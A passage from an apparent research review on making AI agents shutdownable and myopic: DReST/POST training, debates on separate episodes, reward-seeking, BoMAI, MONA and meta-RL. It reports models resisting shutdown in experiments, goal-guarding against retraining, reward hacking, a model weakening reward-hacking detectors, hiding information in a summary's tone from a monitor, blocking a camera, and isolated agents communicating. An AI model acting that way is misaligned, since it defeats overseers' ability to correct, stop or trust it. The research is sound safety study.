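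An agent without this information has to use the same probabilities in every mini-episode. If it chooses the long run with probability p, its two choices will differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so its expected total is

1.949 + 0.105 × 2p(1 − p)

This is 1.949 if the agent always chooses the same length, 1.968 if it chooses the long run 90 per cent of the time, and 2.001 if it chooses each length half the time. The formula contains no bonus for randomness, but random choice is best because an agent that cannot keep track of its choices has no better way to vary them.

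An agent that wants to reach a target total needs a record of its past scores, so designers add one to its state. With DReST, the designer keeps the record and hides it from the agent. The training signal depends on completed runs but produces a disposition that doesn't. For example, an agent that has learned to choose by coin toss will do so in the twentieth run, whatever it did in the first nineteen.

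Thornley and colleagues prove that this holds for any series of more than one mini-episode. Every policy that maximises expected DReST reward over the series has the highest possible score on two measures. The first is usefulness, the expected share of the best available score that the agent achieves, given the length it chose. The second, which they call NEUTRALITY in capitals, is the entropy of the agent's choice of length:

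entropy = −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l)

where P(l) is the probability of choosing length l. With two lengths, the entropy is 1 for an even split, 0.47 for a split of 90 to 10, and 0 if the agent always chooses the same length. The theorem describes the best policies, and only experiments can show whether training finds them.

### From random choice to length neutrality

Thornley and colleagues argue that training an agent to choose its shutdown time at random need not make it choose at random whether to resist shutdown. A deployed agent will not be choosing between definite lengths of time to run, they say, because people might shut it down early or late whether or not it resists. Its actions only change the probabilities. The risk of resistance therefore depends on whether the agent has length neutrality, meaning that it won't give anything up to make one length more likely than another.

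They argue informally that POST should lead to length neutrality. Someone who can choose either of two options has no reason to toss a coin and then pay to bias it, since choosing the preferred option directly costs nothing. An agent that chose randomly between lengths but spent resources to change their probabilities would be making the same mistake. They expect training to remove this mistake from advanced agents.

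Their fuller argument adds conditions that they think advanced agents are likely to satisfy. One is that an agent with no preference between two lotteries would rather not give anything up to shift probability from one to the other. Another, called Maximality, is that the agent never chooses an option if it prefers another available option, and chooses at random among the rest. They also assume that for every way of resisting shutdown, the agent has a way of not resisting that leaves the same lengths possible, is at least as good at every length, and is better at one or more.

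For example, suppose an agent could spend time hiding from its operators. Hiding would make a late shutdown more likely, but the agent's work would be worse however long it ran. The agent has no preference between shorter and longer runs, so it would rather not accept worse work for a better chance of a late shutdown. By Maximality, it will work instead of hiding.

The argument has gaps when an agent can resist shutdown without giving anything up. Length neutrality doesn't rule out delaying shutdown in such cases, though an agent with POST would have no preference for doing so. POST also doesn't stop an agent from creating other agents that would help it do better at every trajectory length, and those agents might resist shutdown.

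Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proves that POST and some other conditions imply a stronger property, Neutrality+. If options X and Y leave the same finite set of lengths possible, the agent chooses X whenever

Σₗ u(X | l) > Σₗ u(Y | l)

where u(X | l) is the expected utility of X if the run has length l. This is the usual formula for expected utility without the probabilities of the different lengths.

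Suppose an agent is summarising a legal case. It has a 65 per cent chance of shutting down after 60,000 steps, when its summary would score 3, and a 35 per cent chance of shutting down after 110,000 steps, when it would score 9. It could spend time writing a script that raises the chance of the longer run to 75 per cent, but this would reduce the scores to 1 and 7. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, so an agent that maximises the expected score will write it. If utility is equal to the score, the sum in Thornley's formula falls from 12 to 8, so an agent with Neutrality+ won't write it. Giving the two lengths different weights would not change its choice, because the script makes the summary worse at both.

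### Experiments on small grids

Thornley and colleagues tested DReST on simple agents that moved around a grid collecting coins. In their main example, a run lasted four steps unless the agent pressed a button that added four more. The most valuable coin it could reach was worth 2 without the button and 3 with it. The agents used a table of action probabilities instead of a neural network. The researchers trained ten agents with DReST, grouping runs into series of 64, and ten with a default reward equal to the value of the coins, for 131,072 runs per agent.

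The default agents almost always pressed the button (entropy 0.20), while the DReST agents pressed it about half the time (entropy 0.99). Usefulness was 0.94 for the default agents and 0.90 for the DReST agents, and both learned to collect coins at about the same speed. This is encouraging because DReST needs many runs in the same environment, which could have slowed learning.

In more realistic tasks, designers may not know the highest possible score at each length. The researchers therefore left out the division by m and varied the value of one coin from 0.01 to 100 while keeping the other at 1. The entropy stayed above 0.5 for values between 0.1 and 10. At an entropy of 0.5, the agent chooses the less common length about 11 per cent of the time. A rough estimate of m may therefore be enough to keep the agent's choices random, though not evenly split.

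Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 new ones. They used two common training algorithms, PPO and A2C, and repeated the training five times for each algorithm and reward. The table gives the average results on the new grids.

| Algorithm and reward | Entropy of chosen lengths | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
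| PPO, default | 0.000 | 0.667 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.747 | 0.742 |
| A2C, default | 0.000 | 0.635 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.769 | 0.742 |

The default agents were more useful on the training grids, but the DReST agents were more useful on the new ones. Cullen and colleagues had not expected this, and suggest that choosing at random keeps agents from fitting their behaviour too closely to the training grids, as other ways of adding randomness do. If so, the gain may have little to do with shutdown. Usefulness compares each run only with the best possible run of the same length, so the DReST agents did not necessarily collect more coins overall.

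### Experiments with language models

Cullen and colleagues also trained language models with DReST. On 7 October 2026 they replaced their first language-model results because they had found that the order of the options partly explained some of those results. A model that tends to pick the first option can seem to choose at random if the order keeps changing. In the new experiments, they used larger models, randomised the order of the options and had the models reason briefly before answering.

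The researchers trained four models on 2,048 questions, most of which offered four options like those in the economist's task. Each model gave 32 separate answers to each question, and these formed a meta-episode. The model produced the answers in parallel, so they had no natural order. The researchers therefore averaged the reward over every possible order, which made it depend only on how many answers chose each length. This shows that DReST needs only a group of runs that affect one another's rewards but have no access to one another, so it can work without completed episodes.

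The researchers then tested the models on 500 questions about new kinds of tasks, collecting eight answers to each. The DReST models had entropies between 0.65 and 0.88, compared with 0.02 to 0.06 for models trained with the default reward. Eight tosses of a fair coin would average only about 0.90, because they often split unevenly. All the DReST models scored at least 0.99 on usefulness. Almost all the randomness remained when the researchers compared only answers to the same question with the options in the same order.

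In a second test, the researchers used 500 questions like the one about the legal case to see whether the models would accept lower scores at both lengths to make a longer run more likely. None of the models had trained on choices between probabilities of shutdown. The researchers also wrote 300 questions in which this trade raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points. The table shows the percentage of answers in which the models made the trade.

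| Model | Main test, default | Main test, DReST | Small gain, default | Small gain, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0 | 67.7 | 70.9 | 44.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4 | 93.4 | 90.7 | 73.4 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1 | 66.2 | 75.7 | 48.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4 | 75.4 | 92.9 | 71.2 |

DReST made every model pay less often, so its effect carried over to a kind of choice that wasn't in the training. But an agent with length neutrality would never pay, and on the main test all four models still paid in about two-thirds or more of their answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b chose between definite lengths almost as randomly as a coin flip, yet paid 75 per cent of the time to change the probabilities. According to the coin argument, competent agents should avoid this combination. Either these models don't have POST firmly enough, or they don't satisfy the argument's other conditions.

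The results for small gains look better, but the researchers added that test after noticing that DReST had its largest effect when there was little to gain. This makes it weaker evidence than a test planned in advance.

A general increase in randomness would not fully explain DReST's results. It would move the percentages towards 50 but not below, and Qwen and Granite both fell below 50 on the small-gain test. The DReST models also behaved sensibly on other questions. They influenced shutdown in at least 95 per cent of answers when doing so improved the score at one length or both without lowering it at either, and in at most 8 per cent when it lowered the score at both lengths and on average. Raising the temperature of the untrained Qwen model, a setting that makes its answers more random, changed how often it accepted a loss to influence shutdown by only about two percentage points. However,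 no temperature made it as random as DReST did, so Cullen and colleagues could not compare DReST with an equally random alternative.

The models also only answered questions about imaginary shutdowns. Cullen and colleagues plan to test agents that carry out tasks in more realistic environments.

### Does the method cost too much performance?

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that POST makes agents worse at their jobs. His paper appeared in June in response to the first version of the study by Cullen and colleagues, but his objection doesn't depend on the language-model results.

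In his example, a run lasts two steps, and pressing a button adds three more. The agent can reach one coin without the button and both coins with it. If each coin is worth 1, an ordinary agent will press the button and collect 2 every time. An agent with POST that chooses each length half the time will average 1.5. Both have a usefulness of 1, because each does as well as possible for the length it chooses.

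The loss grows with the value of the longer run. If the button gave access to coins worth 100, the agent with POST would average 50.5. Thorstad points out that the number of lost coins has no limit. In this case the agent still gets at least half of what it could have, but an agent with length neutrality can do much worse when it has to give up some value to change the probabilities. Suppose a task is worth 1 if the agent shuts down early and 100 if it shuts down late, and the chance of a late shutdown is 1 per cent. Giving up 0.1 would raise that chance to 99 per cent and the expected value from 1.99 to 98.91. The agent will refuse, because it would have 0.1 less whether it shut down early or late.

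Thorstad compares such an agent to someone who argues against paying taxes because they will either go to jail for nonpayment or they won't, and either way they would be better off with the money. The argument fails because paying makes jail less likely. An agent with POST similarly does its best for each possible run length without considering that it could make its run longer.

The agent's reasoning does have the same structure as the tax dodger's, but the tax dodger wants to stay out of jail and so is making a mistake by their own standards. An agent with POST does not prefer a longer run, so the person who wanted the coins bears the loss. The designers also want the agent to ignore its effect on the length of its run, because that effect would otherwise give it a reason to resist shutdown. Some loss of performance is therefore part of the method. Thorstad acknowledges that Cullen and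 colleagues know their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary one, and suggests reading them as trading some competence for safety.

Thornley argues that agents with Neutrality+ can still be useful. They would behave much like expected utility maximisers that are certain they cannot affect their chance of shutdown at any moment. A person with the same certainty about their own death could still hold a job and plan for next year, but would see no point in wearing a seat belt. Designers can also train the agent to prefer finishing its tasks sooner.

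If this is right, the loss should be confined to tasks where the agent must act to keep itself running. An agent that maintains billing software could still repair files and write reports, but it wouldn't give up any quality to keep its own server from switching off halfway through. Its operators could keep the server running instead, though they might have to step in often on jobs that last for weeks. Cullen and colleagues have measured how well agents do at each length, but not yet how much work they complete overall, so nobody knows how large the loss would be in practice.

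Whether the loss is worth accepting also depends on how hard it is to find another way to stop agents from resisting shutdown. Thorstad argues that existing work has not shown this to be hard in the cases that matter most, where carrying on would lead to a catastrophe. He discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models were solving a list of maths problems when they learned that asking for another problem would shut them down. The three most capable models avoided shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the instructions told them to allow shutdown, the figure fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining more clearly what they should do.

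Thorstad also thinks that an agent that cares what people want would treat an urgent request to shut down as a reason to stop. Supporters of POST could reply that they intend it for agents whose goals have turned out wrong, which may not care what people want. Thorstad answers that an imperfectly aligned agent can still care enough to avoid a catastrophe, just as his dog sometimes disobeys him but will not eat him. If he is right, POST sacrifices performance to prevent a problem that may be rare. But a safeguard that doesn't depend on an agent's goals is worth much more if training can produce capable agents that are indifferent to people's wishes.

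### What happens when a deployed agent has a memory?

DReST training hides the agent's earlier runs from it, but a deployed agent may have notes about them. If those notes show that its last three runs were short, an agent that has learned to choose at random will still do so, while one that has learned to keep the numbers of short and long runs equal will choose a long one. In training, the second agent has no record of earlier runs and can do no better than choose at random, so both agents behave the same way and earn the same reward.

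If the agent had learned to pursue the DReST reward itself, its notes could even give it a reason to accept a lower score for a longer run. With λ at 0.9, after one short run, a long run that scored above 90 per cent of its maximum would earn more reward than another perfect short run. Once the agent had completed ten more short runs than long ones, a long run would need to score only about 35 per cent of its maximum (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). The agent would be willing to give up more and more quality to change its shutdown time, which is the opposite of length neutrality.

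The agent may more naturally learn to choose at random, because that doesn't require it to keep a count, and training doesn't reward it for looking for one. The experiments don't settle this, since none gave an agent a record of its earlier runs. Researchers could test it by adding an invented history of shutdown times to the questions and checking whether the models' choices change.

Further training could also undo the effect. If developers continued to use DReST after giving the agent a memory of earlier runs in the same series, alternating would earn more than choosing at random, and training would gradually push the agent towards alternating. The agent could have a memory in deployment, but any DReST training would still have to keep it from seeing other runs in the series.

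Memory also makes it less clear when a trajectory ends. In the experiments, every run ended with a single shutdown. If an agent stops on Tuesday and another copy continues from its notes on Wednesday, this could count as two short runs or one long one. An agent with no preference about how long each copy runs might still sacrifice some quality to make sure its notes reach the next copy.

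## Does training on separate episodes produce an agent that cares only about the present one?

DReST deliberately makes the reward for one episode depend on others. Developers more often score each episode separately, but this doesn't guarantee an agent that cares only about its current episode. Experiments have found that separate scoring can sometimes reward an agent for serving other episodes. Even when it doesn't, nothing about how training works guarantees that agents acquire only the concerns it rewards.

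### Two meanings of "episode"

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two things that people call an episode. The intuitive episode is whatever natural unit a designer chooses to score, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The incentivised episode is the span of time over which training actively penalises an agent for neglecting the consequences of its actions. Training can only do this for consequences that can affect the updates to the agent's weights. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, nothing that happens after 1 July can affect an update, so the incentivised episode is at most six months long and may be much shorter.

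Suppose an agent can either take 1 point for itself each day or give 10 points to the agent that works the next day, and the designer calls each day an episode. If each update depends only on the points earned on the day of the action, training will favour taking the point, and the incentivised episode will be one day, as the designer intended. If the designer instead trains many agents for ten days and keeps those with the highest totals, an agent that always takes the point will have 10, and one that always gives will have 90, because it receives 10 points on every day except the first. The incentivised episode then covers all ten days, even if the designer still calls each day an episode.

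If the prediction of each word counts as an episode, training a language model also favours computations that help only in later episodes. This is because, in the standard design, the computations a model performs at one word remain available when it predicts later words.

### A test in which earlier actions change later rewards

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduces a simple test of whether a training method produces short-sighted agents. At each step, an agent chooses to cooperate or defect without seeing its earlier choices. Its reward depends on its current choice and the previous one.

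| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the reward at the present step by 0.5 and lowers the reward at the next step by 1. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0 per step, while one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the discount factor to 0, which makes each step its own episode, and counted an agent as passing if it learned to defect.

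Agents trained by an ordinary policy-gradient method, which makes actions more likely according to the reward that follows them, almost always passed. Having cooperated last time adds 1 to the reward for either choice, so on average it doesn't affect which choice the update favours, much as it doesn't affect the decisions of an agent that maximises its total reward. Defecting earns an extra 0.5, so the update favours defecting.

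Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many agents side by side and, at regular intervals, replaces the lowest-scoring 20 per cent with copies of agents from the top 20 per cent. With large populations and short intervals, the agents often learned to cooperate, even though each still updated its policy using only its immediate reward.

One explanation is that the outer loop compares learners over a longer period, so it can favour those whose earlier cooperation left them better off. But the effect appeared even when the interval was a single step. The researchers suggest that a correlation also contributed. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated at the last step too, so steady cooperators score 0 and steady defectors score −0.5. Selection then favours the cooperators, although any one of them would score higher by defecting.

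This resembles evidential decision theory, under which Tim may accept a shock because accepting is good news about how many he has already had. Carlsmith compares ordinary policy-gradient training to causal decision theory, because such training gives an action no credit for the kind of episode the agent happened to start in.

To test the two explanations separately, the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised the total reward over each interval. Cooperation then appeared only when the interval was longer than one step. They also tried Q-learning without an outer loop. This method estimates the average reward that follows each action and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time. When such an agent first defects, it earns 0.5, which raises its estimate for defecting. If it defects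 again, it earns −0.5, which lowers that estimate, so the two estimates can stay close while the agent mostly cooperates. These runs began with a cooperative first state and one artificial memory of defecting and losing 0.5. Without such a start, the agents always learned to defect.

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, in which learners rotate through different copies of the environment, so the benefit of cooperating goes to whichever learner arrives next. In most cases this reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training, though it remained as high as 20 per cent with ten learners and an interval of one step. Context swapping did not help in a simulated news service, where population-based training made a recommendation system more accurate but also made the users' interests and the mix of users change faster. The researchers had built these effects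 into the simulation, so it cannot show how often they occur in real services.

The agents in the cooperation test had a policy with only one adjustable number, so the test can show which behaviour a training method favours, but not what a large model will come to care about. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) reports a related weakness in language models. A model trained to consider only the score for its current step still learned to set up a later step when that score depended on how the episode would turn out.

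### Why a wider concern can survive training

If the incentivised episode really is a single run, training puts no direct pressure on the agent to care about anything later, because what happens after the run doesn't affect the updates the agent receives.

Training on separate episodes may not push an agent to ignore what happens outside the present one. Carlsmith imagines training a model to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. The model might learn the goal of getting coins within the ten minutes, or of getting coins over all time. If its actions can't affect anything after the ten minutes, both goals lead to the same behaviour and earn the same reward.

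The two aims lead to different behavior when one episode can affect another. If training scores each day separately, it will discourage the billing agent from giving up part of today's score to write tests for tomorrow, and may weaken whatever concern for tomorrow led it to write them. Isolating episodes seems the most likely way to produce an agent that cares only about the present one, but it removes this pressure and so makes it easier for wider concerns to survive.

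Researchers have suggested several ways an agent could come to care about more than the present episode. An aim may be simpler to represent without a time limit than with one, and training may favour simpler solutions. A language model also learns to imitate people, who usually have long-term plans, and it may carry some of those plans into its work. Developers who try many training setups and keep the best one are running an informal outer loop, although its selection is probably much weaker than in Krueger's experiments.

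Short-term rewards can also reflect long-term judgements. Suppose a programmer scores each new software feature by guessing how many users it will attract over the next year. An agent that learns to make the same forecast, and chooses features accordingly, will score well. It will then be choosing features for their effects over a year, although every reward arrived within a day. Carlsmith does not count that year as part of the incentivised episode, because the training update responds to the programmer's guess, not to the users who later arrive.

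Training on separate episodes could also produce long-term concern in an agent that understands its own training. Suppose an agent wants only blue stamps, but training rewards it for stamps of every colour. If it cares only about the present episode, it will pass up other stamps and score badly. If it cares about blue stamps indefinitely, it may collect every colour for now so that training doesn't change its preference and it can pursue blue stamps later. The longer-term aim would earn more reward within each episode, so training could strengthen it. This requires a capable agent with a mistaken aim, and training might correct the aim instead. The argument gives little indication of how likely this outcome is.

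### Reward shapes an agent without having to be its goal

These arguments leave open whether the agent would care about reward at all. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reward strengthens the patterns of thought and behaviour that led to it, and that these need not include thinking about reward.

Alex Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens the processes that the robot's network used to recognise, approach and pick up the rubbish. Suppose the robot later discovers that pressing the button produces reward and changes how it is trained. This knowledge played no part in the behaviour that training strengthened, so the robot may have no wish to press the button. If it cares about clearing up rubbish, it may even avoid the button, because it can predict that pressing it would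 make it care about the button instead.

Training selects agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it need not eventually select those that want reward, because selection for reward is equally selection for anything that always accompanies it. For the coding agent, this could include working programs and passed tests. Similarly, evolution selected organisms that passed on their genes without making them care mainly about doing so.

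This reply shows that wanting reward is not inevitable, but does not make it unlikely. Turner accepts that training on many kinds of task may reinforce thoughts about reward in all of them, but thoughts about rubbish in only a few. He still thinks reward will probably be a secondary motive at most. In 2023 he added a note limiting the argument to policy-gradient methods that do not plan with an explicit model of the environment. He also accepts that an idealised agent that explicitly searches for the actions with the most expected reward does aim at reward.

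If he is right, the end of an episode may not matter especially to a trained agent. A robot that cares about a clean room has no obvious reason to stop caring when it receives a score. If it had a record of yesterday's work, it might want to finish a job from an episode that had already ended and been scored.

### Two kinds of reward-seeker

In a 2026 analysis, two researchers distinguish reward-seeking agents by which episodes they want reward in. An on-episode reward-seeker wants as much reward as possible in its current episode. A beyond-episode reward-seeker also wants reward in other episodes, such as those of every copy of the model with the same weights.

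The researchers suggest that a language model may begin with the wider aim. The texts it learns from usually refer to an AI system by a single name, as if all its copies were one individual, and some developers train their models to have a consistent character. When such a model starts to seek reward, it may count reward to any copy as its own.

Later training could narrow this aim if episodes affect one another. When several copies work on the same program and each is scored on its own part, a copy that stops to help another will lose reward. A copy will also lose reward if it spends time trying to influence a future evaluator, or protects another copy by leaving its misconduct out of a confession. According to the analysis, training on tasks with automatically checkable answers mostly lacks such interactions now, but they will probably become more common. METR, an organisation that evaluates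 AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated with one another in an incident that July, so developers cannot assume that runs are independent just because they set them up separately.

An agent under this pressure might lose its wider aim or learn to hide it. The researchers call the second response goal-guarding: the agent gives up some reward for other episodes now so that training does not remove its concern for them. They think losing the aim is somewhat more likely, for several reasons. Planning around training takes extra reasoning, and the agent may make serious mistakes, such as believing that training has finished when it hasn't. Opportunities to help other copies are common in training, so an agent with the wider aim will often be tempted to reveal it. Losing the aim also requires only a small change, because both kinds of agent want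 reward and differ only in whose reward they count.

Some considerations suggest that this training could instead produce an agent that cares about future episodes. Such an agent has a reason to pass its developers' tests, because failing them could keep it out of use. An on-episode reward-seeker has no such reason, so developers may find it easier to detect and reject. After release, notes passed from one run to the next could also gradually lead an agent to care about later episodes.

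For models in the near future, the researchers give these tentative probabilities:

| Type of reward-seeker | Probability |
|---|---|
| On-episode | 55% |
| Beyond-episode, without goal-guarding | 20% |
| Beyond-episode, with goal-guarding | 25% |

The figures apply only to models that are one of these three types. They do not give the chance that a model seeks reward at all, which may be low if Turner is right.

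Little evidence supports these probabilities, which are best read as the researchers' summary of mostly untested arguments. In one transcript, a model was asked to write instructions for detecting reward hacking and quietly weakened them, although nobody would apply them to its current episode. This may suggest that it cared about other episodes, but other researchers had built the model specifically to reward hack. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 has occasionally expressed concern about a conversation ending, which suggests that it partly identifies with a single run. Neither observation measures how a model would trade reward in one episode against reward in another.

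An agent that seeks reward beyond the present episode need not care about completed episodes in a way that affects its choices. It may count all its past reward, but as long as those scores are fixed, they add the same amount to the total for every option.

### Scores that change after the run

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra has argued that developers would find it natural to edit rewards retroactively. They could give an agent a provisional score as soon as it finished an hour's work, so that training did not have to wait, and then revise the score as they learned more about the results. She expected this to improve the agent's long-range planning. She was predicting what developers at a hypothetical company would do, not describing an established practice.

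The revision can work through a second update. Suppose a software repair scores 0.7 when the agent submits it, and a fault found a month later lowers the score to 0.2. In a simple training method, a score of 0.7 moves the weights by 0.7g, where g is the change that would make the agent's actions in that run more likely. The correction is

(0.2 − 0.7)g = −0.5g

and the total is 0.2g, as if the agent had received the lower score at the start. In practice the match is only approximate, because other updates will have altered the weights during the month.

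The intuitive episode still lasts an hour, but the incentivised episode now lasts at least a month, since what happens during that month affects the update. The run has ended, but it isn't complete in the sense used here because its score can still change. Revising the score makes an agent that submits fragile repairs less likely to keep a high score for them. It could also train the agent to care about events long after the run, and a reader who discussed the proposal with Cotra worried that the agent might come to care about outcomes months away.

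An agent that already cares about reward in other episodes would have a reason to return to its old work. If it found last month's fault while doing another job, it could protect the earlier score by repairing the fault or hiding it from the reviewer. The revised score would not reinforce either action if it updates only the actions in the original run. But suppose the agent had left a note during the original run telling later runs not to draw attention to that part of the program. If the note worked, the original run would keep its 0.7, and training would reinforce writing the note.

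Revising scores after seeing results therefore makes them more accurate in one way, but also easier to manipulate. Whether this does more good than harm depends on how well reviewers can see the effects of later runs on the evidence.

### Boxed myopic AI

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent intended to care only about the present episode, called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages and enters its rewards. If the operator asks to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn a reward of 0.

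BoMAI chooses actions only to maximise its reward for the current episode. It cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has received all the reward it cares about, so gaining power outside would not help it. Past episodes have no weight in its objective, but it still uses them as evidence, predicting what will happen next from the whole history of its interactions.

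The argument depends on the scores staying fixed after the door opens. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, observe that rewards are stored in a computer's memory, which someone could alter. BoMAI might suspect that the number finally left in memory counts, rather than the one the operator entered. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into starting a process outside that later changes the number. If nobody had ever tampered with the memory, BoMAI's past experience would not refute this suspicion.

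Cohen and colleagues' solution is to make BoMAI favour models of the world that need little memory during an episode. A model in which outside events can change the current rewards has to keep track of those events, so it should need more memory than one that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens. They prove that if this holds for sufficiently accurate models, a severe enough penalty on memory makes BoMAI very likely to eventually settle on a model that gives it no reason to influence the outside world.

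The evidence for the assumption is slight. "Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" compares agents on ten simulated tasks and finds that those for larger environments tended to use wider neural networks, a result it describes as preliminary. The paper also proves that BoMAI will eventually earn at least as much reward as a human mentor whom it consults less and less often. However, BoMAI could not run on any real computer, because it has to consider an enormous range of possible worlds. It could also still mislead the operator within an episode, because convincing answers earn reward whether or not they are correct.

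### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, limits the agent's horizon to a single step. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for rewards that arrive later in the episode. Under MONA its score is

immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer before the results are known.

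Farquhar and colleagues wanted to prevent strategies in which an early action sets up an undeserved reward later. In their first experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, even if they didn't cover the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write very easy tests, so its code scored highly on them but did badly on separate, better tests. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but wrote better code.

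In the second experiment, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used the summary to decide whether to approve the loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. A monitor did not notice this, but changing only the nationality in the original applications made the model's decisions much worse. The MONA model's decisions were about as good as they could be without knowing nationality, and changing the nationality made little difference to them.

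In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, yet it still hid the information in the tone. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training began, so the penalty may not explain the concealment.

A third experiment used a simple grid in which an agent earned a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the episode after one box, but the agent could block the camera's view and push in a second. Agents with a long horizon learned to do this, but the MONA agent didn't. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, though at some horizons it still performed well without blocking the camera.

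The benefit disappeared when approval depended on outcomes. In a variation on the loan experiment, the researchers had a frozen model make the decision from the summary and based approval on whether that decision was right. The model being trained again learned to signal nationality through tone, because the frozen model responded to it. Retroactive scoring carries the same risk, since it also lets an action's results affect its score. At the extreme, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, an overseer who waits until the episode ends and calculates approval from the final reward has recreated ordinary training.

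Other researchers recommend more hindsight. Liang and colleagues proposed in 2025 that overseers should see a simulation of an answer's consequences before they score it, because people otherwise reward answers that merely please them. That problem arises within a single step, so MONA cannot solve it. For example, the programming model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer without solving the task. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to address such faults by improving oversight of individual steps, which they think will usually be easier than detecting a plan spread over many steps.

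MONA also gives up good strategies that an overseer cannot recognise in advance. The Go program AlphaGo once played a move that looked like a mistake to leading players but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would be unlikely to teach such a move. MONA's designers therefore do not recommend it for current systems, whose faults they consider limited enough to find and correct.

The experiments with language models had only two steps per episode, so they do not show how MONA would affect an agent that works on linked jobs for weeks. A developer could treat each job as one step, but Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping each step small enough for an overseer to judge accurately, and a whole job may be much larger than that. They also say that MONA removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning provides. A model that acquired longer-term aims before this training could still act on them.

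## What should an agent that remembers earlier episodes do about them?

Whatever an agent has come to care about in training, it could use a record of its earlier episodes to learn from them, continue a project it began, undo damage it caused, or tell someone what it did. Researchers have studied all four, mostly separately. Each uses the record differently, and only some require the agent's objective to refer to the past.

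### Learning from earlier attempts

Meta-reinforcement learning trains agents to make good use of a memory that lasts from one episode to the next. The agent gets several episodes of the same task in a row, called a trial, and is trained to maximise its total reward over the trial. The next trial may involve a different task, so the agent has to learn how to find out which task it is facing instead of relying on one memorised solution.

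Two research groups introduced an early version, called RL², in 2016. It uses a recurrent neural network, whose internal activity carries over from one step to the next and, within a trial, from one episode to the next.

*What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (Alver and Precup, 2021) examines what such an agent remembers. Its simplest task has two slot machines, one that always pays 1 and one that never pays, and the agent isn't told which is which. Each pull counts as an episode, and ten pulls make up a trial. The trained agent picks a machine at random for the first pull and the paying machine for the other nine, so it earns 0.5 + 9 = 9.5 on average.

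Alver and Precup then trained a second agent whose memory they wiped after every pull. To make up for this, they told it which machine paid, starting after the first pull. It learned the same behaviour and also averaged 9.5. In a corridor with the goal at one end or the other, both kinds of agent searched for the goal in the first episode and went straight to it in the second.

This suggests that the first agent's memory worked as a belief about which task it was facing. The agent needed to know only which machine to use next, not that it had lost the first pull. The experiment separates evidence from value by replacing the memory of an episode with what the agent could have learned from it. If nothing changes, the episode mattered only as evidence.

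These tasks were very simple, with only two possibilities to tell apart. Alver and Precup also use their account to explain some failures of RL². In one experiment by other researchers, a simulated ant robot trained to walk forwards could not adapt to walking backwards. Alver and Precup argue that walking backwards was not one of the tasks the agent had learned to recognise, so its experience could not lead it to the right belief.

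Language models can keep their memories as text. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model with 4 billion parameters using a method called LaMer. The model gets up to three attempts at a task, each from the same starting point, and stops once it succeeds. After a failed attempt, it writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next one. It can then read both the reflection and the record of the attempt.

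The training gives early attempts credit for later successes. If g(n, t) is the return within attempt n from step t onwards, the return that training uses is

G(n, t) = g(n, t) + δg(n + 1, 0) + δ²g(n + 2, 0) + …

where δ is a discount factor between attempts, which Jiang and colleagues usually set to 0.6. An action in the first attempt gets credit for success in the second, but an action in the second gets none for anything that happened in the first. As with the return for a single episode, the sum includes only rewards still to come.

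Suppose a model can try a puzzle in two ways. A direct approach succeeds 50 per cent of the time, but if it fails, the model learns little and has only a 20 per cent chance on its second attempt. An exploratory approach succeeds 40 per cent of the time, and if it fails, the second attempt has a 60 per cent chance. If only the first attempt counts, the direct approach is better. With two attempts and δ at 0.6, the direct approach is worth 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.56, and the exploratory one is worth 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.62.

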